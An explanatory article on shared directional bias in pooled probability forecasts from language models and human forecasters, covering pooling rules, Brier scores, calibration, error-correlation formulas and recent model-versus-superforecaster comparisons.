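# Shared Bias in Pooled Probability Forecasts from Language Models and Humans

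## What does it mean for pooled probability forecasts to share a bias?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. When several forecasters disagree, a common remedy is to pool their forecasts into one. The members of the pool may be people, prediction markets or large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Pooling works better when members err in different directions than when they err the same way, because forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low. A pool has a shared bias when all or most of its members err in the same direction on average over many questions, putting the probability of Yes either too high or too low.

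"Will the two governments sign a ceasefire before 1 March?" is an invented example of a binary question, which resolves Yes (1) or No (0) according to stated criteria by a stated date. Three LLMs give probabilities of 62%, 70% and 90% for Yes, and a crowd of human forecasters gives 58%, so all four forecasts lean towards Yes.

The mean of the four numbers is 70%. The median, halfway between the middle two, is 66%. Another method averages the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale, 50% is zero, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. The log odds of the four forecasts are 0.49, 0.85, 2.20 and 0.32, and their average of 0.96 converts back to 72%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the mean of probabilities the "linear pool" and the average of log odds the "logarithmic pool". The logarithmic pool is highest here because the log odds scale stretches near 0% and 100%, so the confident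 90% counts for more. The median doesn't depend on how far that forecast is from the others. All three pools fall between the lowest forecast, 58%, and the highest, 90%, so if every forecast is too high, the pool is too.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, collected a real set of such forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets the forecasts of three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, beside those of experts and of the online forecasting community Metaculus. For six events, it gives the expert forecasts both as raw medians and after a correction for pessimism, which in effect removes a bias the experts shared. The forecasts date from different weeks between mid-June and mid-August, so pooling them would also mix forecasters who had seen different news.

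### Error on one question and bias over many

Suppose the ceasefire question resolves No, and the same four forecasters also answered five other invented questions. The pool in the table is the mean of the four forecasts. Signed error is forecast minus outcome, so a positive number means the forecast was too high.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Crowd | Pool | Outcome | Signed error of pool |
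|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire signed? | 62% | 70% | 90% | 58% | 70% | No (0) | +0.70 |
| Interest rate raised? | 80% | 85% | 90% | 85% | 85% | Yes (1) | −0.15 |
| Prime minister out? | 40% | 30% | 35% | 15% | 30% | No (0) | +0.30 |
| Trade treaty ratified? | 60% | 65% | 55% | 60% | 60% | Yes (1) | −0.40 |
| Opposition wins election? | 45% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 40% | No (0) | +0.40 |
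| Country leaves alliance? | 20% | 15% | 20% | 5% | 15% | No (0) | +0.15 |

The base rate, the share of questions that resolve Yes, is two in six, or 33%.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. The pool's score is (0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.0225)/6, or about 0.158. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring removes the sign, so the Brier score measures the size of the errors but not their direction.

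Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The pool's three forecasts above 50% average 72%, and two of those three events happened (67%). Its three forecasts below 50% average 28%, and none of those events happened. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Pairing each Yes question in the table with each No question gives eight pairs, and the pool gave the Yes question the higher probability in seven. In the other pair, it gave the treaty (Yes) 60% and the ceasefire (No) 70%. A forecaster can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it ranks every event correctly but sets every probability 15 points too high.

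Directional bias is a nonzero average signed error over a set of questions. The pool's signed errors sum to +1.00 and average +0.17, which equals the average forecast (50%) minus the base rate (33%). The members' averages are +0.18, +0.19 and +0.22 for the models and +0.08 for the crowd. All four are positive, so the members share a bias on these questions, though the crowd's is smaller. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of three LLMs on Metaculus questions, defines signed error and directional bias the same way.

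The ceasefire miss alone would not have shown any of this. If an event really has a 70% chance, 70% is the best possible forecast, yet the event still fails to happen three times in ten. The signed error is +0.70 in those three cases and −0.30 in the other seven, so over many such questions the errors cancel (0.3 × 0.70 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0). Any forecast short of certainty has a non-zero error on every question, so bias is only visible in the average error over a large set of questions. With the six questions above, the standard error of the pool's average is about 0.16, nearly as big as the bias, so luck could easily explain it. With 600 questions and the same spread of errors, the standard error would be about 0.016.

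The average also depends on the set of questions. In the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for AI forecasters, 67% of the binary questions resolved No, and Metaculus puts the figure for its main feed at about 70%. A forecaster who answered 50% to every binary question that season would have had a directional bias of +0.17 without favoring Yes on any of them. A positive average can therefore come from different faults, which need different remedies.

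- **Compression** squeezes forecasts towards 50%. Events that happen 10% of the time get 25%, and events that happen 90% of the time get 75%. Where most questions resolve No, this alone can produce an average lean towards Yes.
- **Shift** moves forecasts towards one answer by a roughly constant amount in log odds. A shift of 0.5 towards Yes turns 10% into 15%, 50% into 62% and 90% into 94%.
- **Common question-level error** is the same mistake about a particular question by most members of the pool, as when all four forecasters believe a false report that the ceasefire text is ready. Such mistakes can point towards Yes on one question and towards No on the next, and then the average signed error may be close to zero although the members go wrong together.

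Two adjustments to a finished forecast, extremizing and Platt scaling, are common in work on pooling. Extremizing multiplies the log odds of a forecast p by a number a > 1, so the new forecast q satisfies ln(q/(1−q)) = a × ln(p/(1−p)). With a = 2, 70% becomes 84% and 30% becomes 16%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) uses the word more broadly, for any move of an average towards the nearer of 0 and 1. Platt scaling adds an intercept b, so that ln(q/(1−q)) = a × ln(p/(1−p)) + b. An analyst fits both a and b to the outcomes of earlier questions. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, 70% becomes 59%.

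### Who the forecasters are

Much of what researchers know about pooling human forecasts comes from volunteers. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament called ACE in which research teams competed to forecast geopolitical events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and called those with the best records "superforecasters". *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) repeats Good Judgment's own claim that the median of the superforecasters' forecasts was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team's.

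Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which was founded in 2015. Its "community prediction" is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a study that uses it as the human forecast is already using a pool. The site also pays a small group of Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their track records and clear written reasoning. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability.

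An AI forecaster, or bot, usually consists of an LLM and software, often called a scaffold, that finds news and organizes the work. Metaculus's own simple bots search the internet, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and submit an aggregate. Other systems are more elaborate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, has an ensemble of models forecast, and then has another LLM analyze their reasoning and produce the final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

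A single entry in a pool may combine several models, and two entries from different companies may use the same model. In the spring 2026 tournament, nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey said they used GPT-5.4 in their final ensemble. The human members are not independent either, because Pros in that tournament could read each other's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments.

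### How close models are to skilled humans

FutureEval compares a team of ten Pros with a team of ten bots on the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Metaculus picks the bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, since adding weaker bots makes the team worse. It pools each team's binary forecasts by taking the median. On a question that resolves Yes, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability). Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 on a binary question means the bot team's probability for the actual outcome was about 0.82 times the Pro team's.

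The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.03 in the second. By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed, with a score of −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the summer score was −0.26 (two-sided p = 0.935). Neither 2026 score is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the spring comparison rests on 99 questions, and its interval is consistent with a Pro lead of almost five points. On the 63 binary questions in that comparison, the bots scored −2.51, slightly worse than their overall score, compared with −14.8 on binary questions a year earlier.

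Humans still lead when compared with bots as individuals rather than as teams, but their lead has shrunk. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the ongoing Metaculus Cup, and de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought the best LLMs were close to the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that they could not compete on social and political questions.

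The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench* and found that expert forecasters were more accurate than the best model. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, still had superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that models would reach parity in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute said that several AI systems had "likely reached parity". For the top system, Cassi's, a test of the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave p = 0.41. It was also the first model to rank above the superforecaster median on the market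 questions.

The institute noted that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation across different questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team and sells superforecasts, objected more strongly that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas discussion and updating are essential to their method. That is a fair objection to the claim of parity with superforecasters at their best. It has less force against FutureEval, where the Pros conferred, both teams answered the same live questions, and the result was much the same.

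Good Judgment also complained that the models had seen the market price for each market question and might be copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, pointed out that the superforecasters had the price too. On the benchmark's 100-point index, resubmitting that price unchanged would earn about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Both scored higher than the price, but neither margin was statistically significant after a correction for the 527 forecasters Dominus tested. The shared starting point matters more for pooling than who won, because where the price was wrong, everyone who started from it was liable to be wrong in the same direction.

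Equal accuracy does not show whether two forecasters share a bias. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 40% to an event that does not, while another gives 60% and 20%. Both have a Brier score of 0.10, but their average signed errors are +0.10 and −0.10, so averaging their forecasts brings the average signed error to zero. If both had answered 80% and 40%, their Brier scores would still be equal, but the averaged forecasts would keep the average signed error of +0.10, a bias towards Yes.

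## When does averaging leave a bias in place?

Averaging leaves a bias in place when every member of a pool has it. Adding members reduces only the part of the error that differs between members, so the benefit of a larger pool depends on how much of the error is shared.

### The error of an averaged forecast

Suppose an event has a true probability π, and each of n forecasters gives π + b + e. The bias b is the same for all of them. The noise e varies between forecasters, with mean zero and standard deviation s, and any two forecasters' noise has correlation r. The mean of the n forecasts is then π + b + ē, where ē is the average noise. Since ē is zero on average, the expected squared error of the mean is b² plus the variance of ē. That variance is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n², which simplifies to s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. So:

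expected squared error = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Only the term containing n shrinks as the pool grows. *Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004) gives a more general version for groups of neural networks whose members may have different biases. In that version, the first term is the square of their average bias.

The table applies the formula to forecasts that are on average 10 percentage points too high (b = 0.10), with s = 0.15 and r = 0.3.

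| Forecasters | Bias, b² | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.0325 |
| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.0120 | 0.0220 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.0183 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0069 | 0.0169 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0.00675 | 0.01675 |

Averaging ten forecasters instead of one cuts the squared error by 44%. Increasing the pool from ten to a hundred cuts the remaining error by 8%, and no number of forecasters brings it below 0.01675. Of that minimum, 0.01 is bias and 0.00675 is correlated noise, the noise that the forecasters share. Bias makes up 31% of a single forecaster's squared error, and its share rises toward 60% as the pool grows.

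Correlated noise and bias have the same effect on any one question, as Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* for panels of judges. Over many questions, only bias shows up in the average signed error, because it pushes the pooled forecast the same way each time, while correlated noise pushes it up on some questions and down on others.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, measured the effect of correlation by the number of independent sources that would be as informative as a given set of dependent ones. They found that the upper limits on this number tend to be "remarkably low". When every pair of forecasters has the same correlation r, n forecasters are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones, as Broomell and Budescu (2009) explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* With r = 0.3, ten forecasters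 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to 3.3. Broomell and Budescu also collected correlations between experts from earlier studies: 0.60 among staff at *Time* magazine forecasting page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. At a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited number of experts are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones. But correlations between forecasts can overstate correlations between errors, since accurate experts agree partly because they are right.

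The equivalent number accounts only for noise. If a thousand independent forecasters are each biased 10 percentage points towards Yes, their average still has an expected squared error of at least 0.01.

Nobody observes the true probability π. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar avoid the idea as controversial in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* and measure forecasts against outcomes. The choice makes little difference to the arithmetic of pooling. If the forecasters know nothing about the outcome beyond what π reflects, the expected Brier score is the squared error above plus π(1 − π), which no forecaster can reduce. For events with a 30% chance, this term adds 0.21 to every row of the table. One forecaster then scores 0.2425, the average of ten scores 0.2283, and a forecaster who always reports π scores 0.21.

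Switching from the mean to the median does not remove a shared bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show that a shared error passes unchanged through any pooling rule whose result shifts by the same amount as the inputs when they all shift equally. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. Averaging log odds has it on the log odds scale, so if every member's log odds are 0.5 too high, the pool's are also 0.5 too high.

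### Why agreement does not reveal a shared bias

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) proved in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that when a pool averages its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is their average squared distance from the pool. In the ceasefire example, the pool gave 70% and the answer was No. The members' squared errors average 0.505 and their disagreement is 0.015, so the pool's squared error is 0.49.

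An observer can calculate disagreement before the outcome is known. In the model with a shared bias, its expected value is s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n), or 0.014 for the ten forecasters above. This value doesn't depend on the bias b. Ten forecasters with no bias would disagree as much as ten who are all 30 points too high, so an observer who sees only the forecasts cannot tell the two groups apart. Krogh and Vedelsby made the related point that low disagreement does not imply low error. Using data from expert panels, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

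### Two groups with different biases

A hybrid pool can do better if models and humans have different biases. Suppose, hypothetically, that the models' average forecast has a bias of +0.10 and the humans' has a bias of +0.04. If the models get weight w and the humans get 1 − w, the hybrid's bias is 0.10w + 0.04(1 − w), or 0.04 + 0.06w. Equal weights give +0.07. Every w between 0 and 1 gives a bias between +0.04 and +0.10, so no ordinary weighted average eliminates the bias.

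A weight of −2/3 on the models and 5/3 on the humans recovers the true probability. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the models would give 60% and the humans 54% on average, and 5/3 × 54 − 2/3 × 60 = 50. In effect, the hybrid uses the gap between the groups to estimate how much both overestimate.

But weights this large magnify the noise, which adds variance. The next table compares the case where the two groups' average noise is uncorrelated with the case where it has a correlation of 0.8. Both cases have ten forecasters in each group and the same noise as before.

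| Weight on models | Bias | Squared error, uncorrelated groups | Squared error, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | 0.0183 | 0.0183 |
| 1/2 | +0.07 | 0.0091 | 0.0124 |
| 0 | +0.04 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| −2/3 | 0 | 0.0268 | 0.0120 |

When the groups are uncorrelated, the unbiased hybrid has about three times the error of the equally weighted hybrid. The equally weighted hybrid also beats the human forecasts alone, even though it is more biased, because averaging over both groups removes more noise. When the groups are highly correlated, subtracting one group's forecasts from the other's cancels much of the noise, and the unbiased hybrid slightly beats the equally weighted one, but the human forecasts alone beat both.

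Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights become optimal when forecasts are highly correlated, which typically happens when they overestimate or underestimate together. Most analysts set negative weights to zero because the weights have to be estimated, and small estimation errors change them a great deal when forecasts are highly correlated. Radchenko and colleagues argue that this rule is often too strict. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, allowing some negative weight improved accuracy by more than 10% in some cases. Those were forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, not probabilities. With probabilities, negative weights can give impossible results. For example, a weight of −2/3 on a model forecast of 90% and 5/3 on a human forecast of 30% gives −10%.

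If both groups have the same bias b, the hybrid's bias is wb + (1 − w)b = b, whatever w is. Negative weights don't help, because the gap between the groups no longer carries any information about the bias. The same holds for any number of forecasters whose weights sum to one. In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan proposed the standard solution, which is to regress past outcomes on the forecasts and include an intercept, a constant added to every combined forecast. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) reviews this method and shows that, in its model, a regression without an intercept stays biased whenever the true intercept differs from zero, even if the weights don't have to sum to one. The correction has to come from information outside the forecasts, usually the outcomes of earlier questions.

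### Compression, shift and common question-level error

So far b has been one constant, but the three faults from the first section change different forecasts by different amounts. The next table shows each fault applied to four invented events with true probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The compressed forecasts lie 40% of the way from the true probability to 50%. The shifted forecasts are 0.5 too high in log odds. The last column shows mistakes that every member of the pool makes about individual questions.

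| True probability | Compression | Shift towards Yes | Common question-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| 20% | 32% | 29% | 12% |
| 30% | 38% | 41% | 42% |
| 60% | 56% | 71% | 44% |
| **Average: 30%** | **38%** | **39%** | **30%** |

Compression gives an average forecast of 38% and a directional bias of +0.08, although these forecasters have no preference for Yes. They pull every forecast towards 50%, and most of the events are unlikely, so most forecasts move up. If forecasts are pulled a fraction k of the way to 50%, the bias is on average k × (0.5 − base rate). The same forecasters would have a bias of −0.08 on events with a base rate of 70%, and none on events with a base rate of 50%.

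The shifted forecasts have almost the same bias, +0.09, but they are too high on every event, including the likely one. For an event with a true probability of 60%, the compressed forecast is 56% and the shifted forecast is 71%. An analyst could hardly tell the two faults apart using only low-probability questions, but could distinguish them by including likely events or by also asking each question in reverse. A forecaster who only compresses and gives an event a 38% chance of happening would give it a 62% chance of not happening. For a forecaster who shifts towards Yes, the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

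Subtracting 8 points from all four compressed forecasts brings their average to the correct 30%, but it also lowers the last forecast from 56% to 48% when it should have gone up to 60%. Moving every forecast in the same direction corrects a shift, but compressed forecasts have to be stretched away from 50%.

Averaging probabilities can also cause compression, because noise in the forecasters' log odds pulls the mean probability towards 50%. Suppose one forecaster's log odds are 1 too high and another's are 1 too low for an event with a true probability of 90%. Their forecasts are about 96% and 77%, which average 86%. For an event with a true probability of 10%, the same errors give an average of 14%. When most events are unlikely, this creates a small lean towards Yes. Averaging the log odds instead would recover 90% and 10%.

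Averages can be too cautious even when every forecaster is well calibrated, because averaging doesn't account for evidence the forecasters don't share. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a coin drawn at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the drawn coin come up heads, so each should put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the best joint forecast. If they saw different flips, the best joint forecast is 4/5, but the average is still 2/3. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so choosing the right adjustment requires knowing what evidence the forecasters shared. This caution does not cause a directional bias by itself, because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities average to the base rate over all questions, and so does the mean of several such forecasters' probabilities.

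Common question-level error has no directional bias in the table, but its squared error is the largest of the three, at about 0.015, compared with 0.012 for compression. It is the correlated noise in the formula for the pool. Each forecaster's noise can be split into a part that everyone shares on a given question, with variance rs², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)s². For s = 0.15 and r = 0.3, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Adding more forecasters would not shrink it. Subtracting a constant or stretching all the forecasts by the same factor would not shrink it either, because the size and direction of the error differ from question to question.

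Fortuna and Bertalanič measured these components in a different task, Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Fifteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered 529 problems about 350 times each, and the study measured errors in powers of ten. For the typical model, the error shared by all its answers to a problem accounted for 91% of the variance in errors across problems. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers to each problem had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty of them are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

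All fifteen models also showed compression, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, but this explained a median of only 17% of the error on particular problems. Recalibrating on problems with known answers removed the models' overall bias but left the problem-level error as large as before. These are small models estimating quantities without access to news, so the percentages may be quite different for frontier models forecasting events, but the study shows that a fitted correction can completely remove a directional bias and still leave most of the shared error.

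### When a pool keeps its lean

If every member of a pool is biased in the same direction, the average is biased in that direction too, as with the three models in Spiro's study, which all leaned towards Yes. The fifteen Fermi models all had positive estimated biases, and the bias of their consensus was exactly as large as their average bias, so pooling even this many models did not reduce it. Had the biases been independent, pooling would have cut it by a factor of almost four. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, say that an analyst should prefer forecasts that fall on opposite sides of the truth but will rarely find them, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. On a binary question, "the truth" here has to mean the underlying probability, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and every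 forecast between those numbers is on the same side of it.

Forecasters' errors are often correlated because the forecasters use the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu modeled experts who weigh several cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices, and found that correlation between the cues was central to correlation between the experts. Giving each forecaster different articles therefore does less to reduce shared error if the articles all rely on one press release. Question wording can also cause shared error. If a question asks whether two governments will *sign* a ceasefire and every forecaster predicts whether the fighting will stop, all their forecasts will be too high whenever an unsigned truce is likely.

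Imitation makes forecasters' errors correlated even when they started with different views. If ten forecasters from the first example all copy one of them, the pool's expected squared error rises from 0.0183 back to 0.0325. If they all move to the group's average instead, the error stays at 0.0183, but their disagreement disappears and the group looks more certain than it should. The shared bias is 0.10 in both cases.

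*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of evidence and imitation using three copies of GPT-5.4-mini that forecast, exchanged views and forecast again. When all three read the same documents and saw each other's probabilities, their disagreement fell by about three quarters and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. In another version, each copy read some documents the others didn't have, and they exchanged arguments without numbers. The table shows the Brier scores on two sets of questions.

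| What the copies read and exchanged | 250 Polymarket questions | 231 FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, probabilities visible | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same documents, arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Partly different documents, arguments only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

Hiding the probabilities accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the Polymarket questions, whereas using different documents accounted for nearly all of it on the FutureX questions. Imitation and shared evidence can evidently both make forecasts worse, but the experiment does not establish which matters more in general. Using different documents also did not remove the lean towards Yes. When Li and colleagues moved the final forecasts towards 30%, adjusting those above it more strongly, the FutureX score improved further, from 0.2212 to 0.2006. They had chosen the size of the adjustment using the Polymarket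 questions, so the FutureX result is a fair test of it.

Weights that ignore past errors also leave a shared bias in place. Equal weights are the usual example, and Wang and colleagues report that simple averages are hard to beat, in part because an analyst who estimates weights from limited data adds new errors. Giving more weight to the more accurate members may reduce the bias only slightly. In the two-group example, weights inversely proportional to each group's squared error against the true probability would give the models 35% of the weight and reduce the bias from +0.07 to +0.061. But an analyst has only Brier scores, which include the 0.21 that comes from chance when events have a 30% probability. Weights inversely proportional to the Brier scores would give the models 49% and leave a bias of +0.069.

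Bates and Granger's 1969 paper started much of the modern research on combining forecasts. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), they first checked each set of forecasts for bias and corrected it, then gave more weight to the set with the smaller errors.

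## Do language models lean in the same direction?

In the most direct test so far, three older language models all leaned towards Yes. The evidence on newer models is less direct, and these models lean in different directions.

### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. Spiro gave the models each question's title and background and asked for a single number without reasoning. The models could not search for news.

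| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | – |
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

The Brier scores imply standard errors of about 0.017 for the average signed errors, so all three are at least four standard errors above zero. Luck in how the questions resolved is therefore unlikely to explain them.

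Leaks are a bigger worry, because the training data of a 2024 model may include the outcome of a 2020 question. Spiro flagged a question as leaked if all three models gave a probability above 95% to an event that happened, or below 5% to one that didn't. This rule flagged 154 questions, or 27%. Leaks tend to hide a bias, since a model that has memorized the outcome makes almost no error. If the errors on the flagged questions were zero, the three models' average signed errors on the other 414 would be about +0.16, +0.10 and +0.19. The published Brier scores imply somewhat larger errors on the flagged questions than the rule allows, but not large enough to reverse the sign of any model's average.

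The rule fails to remove questions whose outcome only one or two models had memorized. It also discards questions that all three models forecast well without having seen the answer, which makes the models look worse on the rest. On the remaining 414 questions, GPT-4o and Gemini barely beat a forecaster who always says 50%.

### What the error correlation measures

Spiro's main result is that the models' signed errors are highly correlated: 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average is 0.77, or 0.78 without the flagged questions. These correlations cannot support Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, which can make the errors correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated.

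Suppose two unbiased models forecast events with true probabilities π, and their noise is independent with standard deviation s. Each model's error is its own noise plus π minus the outcome, and this second part is identical for both. If V is the average outcome variance, meaning the average of π(1 − π), the correlation between their errors is:

r = V/(V + s²)

With V = 0.15 and s = 0.15, r is 0.15/0.1725, or about 0.87. That is higher than Spiro's 0.77, although these two models share neither a bias nor any mistakes. If two forecasters draw every probability at random between 0 and 1, and 30% of the questions resolve Yes, their errors still have a correlation of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.083), or 0.72.

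A correlation of 0.77 between models' errors is compatible with models that lean the same way, opposite ways or not at all. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each model's average error, so adding 10 points to every forecast from one model would leave the correlation unchanged. The average signed errors are much better evidence of a shared bias.

The difference between two models' errors on a question equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels out. Spiro's published figures imply that this difference had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, depending on the pair, so the models disagreed a good deal. The figures also imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have improved the Brier score to about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for the best model and an average of 0.175 across the three. The averaged forecast would still have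 leaned towards Yes by 11 percentage points.

Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. Spiro doesn't say what those correlations measure, but it is almost certainly not what the 0.77 measures. With an outcome variance of 0.15, a correlation of 0.3 would require noise with a standard deviation of 59 percentage points, twice that of the random numbers above. So the comparison doesn't show that models' errors are more correlated than people's.

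*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) partly avoided this problem by looking at which wrong answers models chose. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random choice implies.

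Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on the larger leaderboard, between models with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those factors. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, but the study subtracted a human rating from each model's rating before correlating them, which brings back the problem of a common subtracted term. None of the three tasks involved forecasting. The agreement measure also wouldn't carry over to binary questions, because two wrong answers to a Yes/No question are always the same.

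### Compression or shift?

Compression towards 50% could explain the lean towards Yes in Spiro's study if most of the questions resolved No, but Spiro does not report how many did. If 30% resolved Yes, as in Metaculus's main feed, compression alone would explain Gemini's lean of +0.14 only if it pulled every forecast 70% of the way to 50%.

Compression alone also doesn't explain the calibration results well. Spiro sorted the forecasts into ten bins and calculated the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, ignoring its sign. This average is almost equal to the average signed error (0.115 and 0.118 for GPT-4o, 0.079 and 0.071 for Claude, and 0.149 and 0.140 for Gemini). It would be clearly larger if forecasts were too high in some bins and too low in others, so they must have been too high in nearly every bin where they were noticeably off. A shift towards Yes would produce this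 pattern, but compression alone would not. However, a mixture of compression and random noise could look much the same as a shift, so the calibration figures don't establish which occurred.

An older study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, offers a cleaner comparison because its questions split almost evenly between Yes and No. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, about 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They did so within 48 hours of each question opening, so no model could have learned the outcome. The 1,007 forecasts had a mean of 57% and a median of 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes. Compression can move an average towards 50% but not past it, so the mean of 57% points to a shift towards Yes.

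With so few questions, the lean of 12 points is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so luck could explain it. Schoenegger and colleagues report t = 86.20 for the test that the mean forecast exceeds 50%, but their mean and standard deviation give a t of about 11. Even that calculation treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent, although they cover only 31 questions.

The choice of questions can also affect which way a model appears to lean. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions generated from news articles tend to be about things that happened. If most questions in a set therefore resolve Yes, compression will look like a lean towards No. A model that behaves the same way in two studies could appear to lean in opposite directions because the questions differ.

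### Evidence on newer models

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five models access to search results and compared their forecasts on 113 binary questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They compared the forecasts directly, without subtracting the outcome. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

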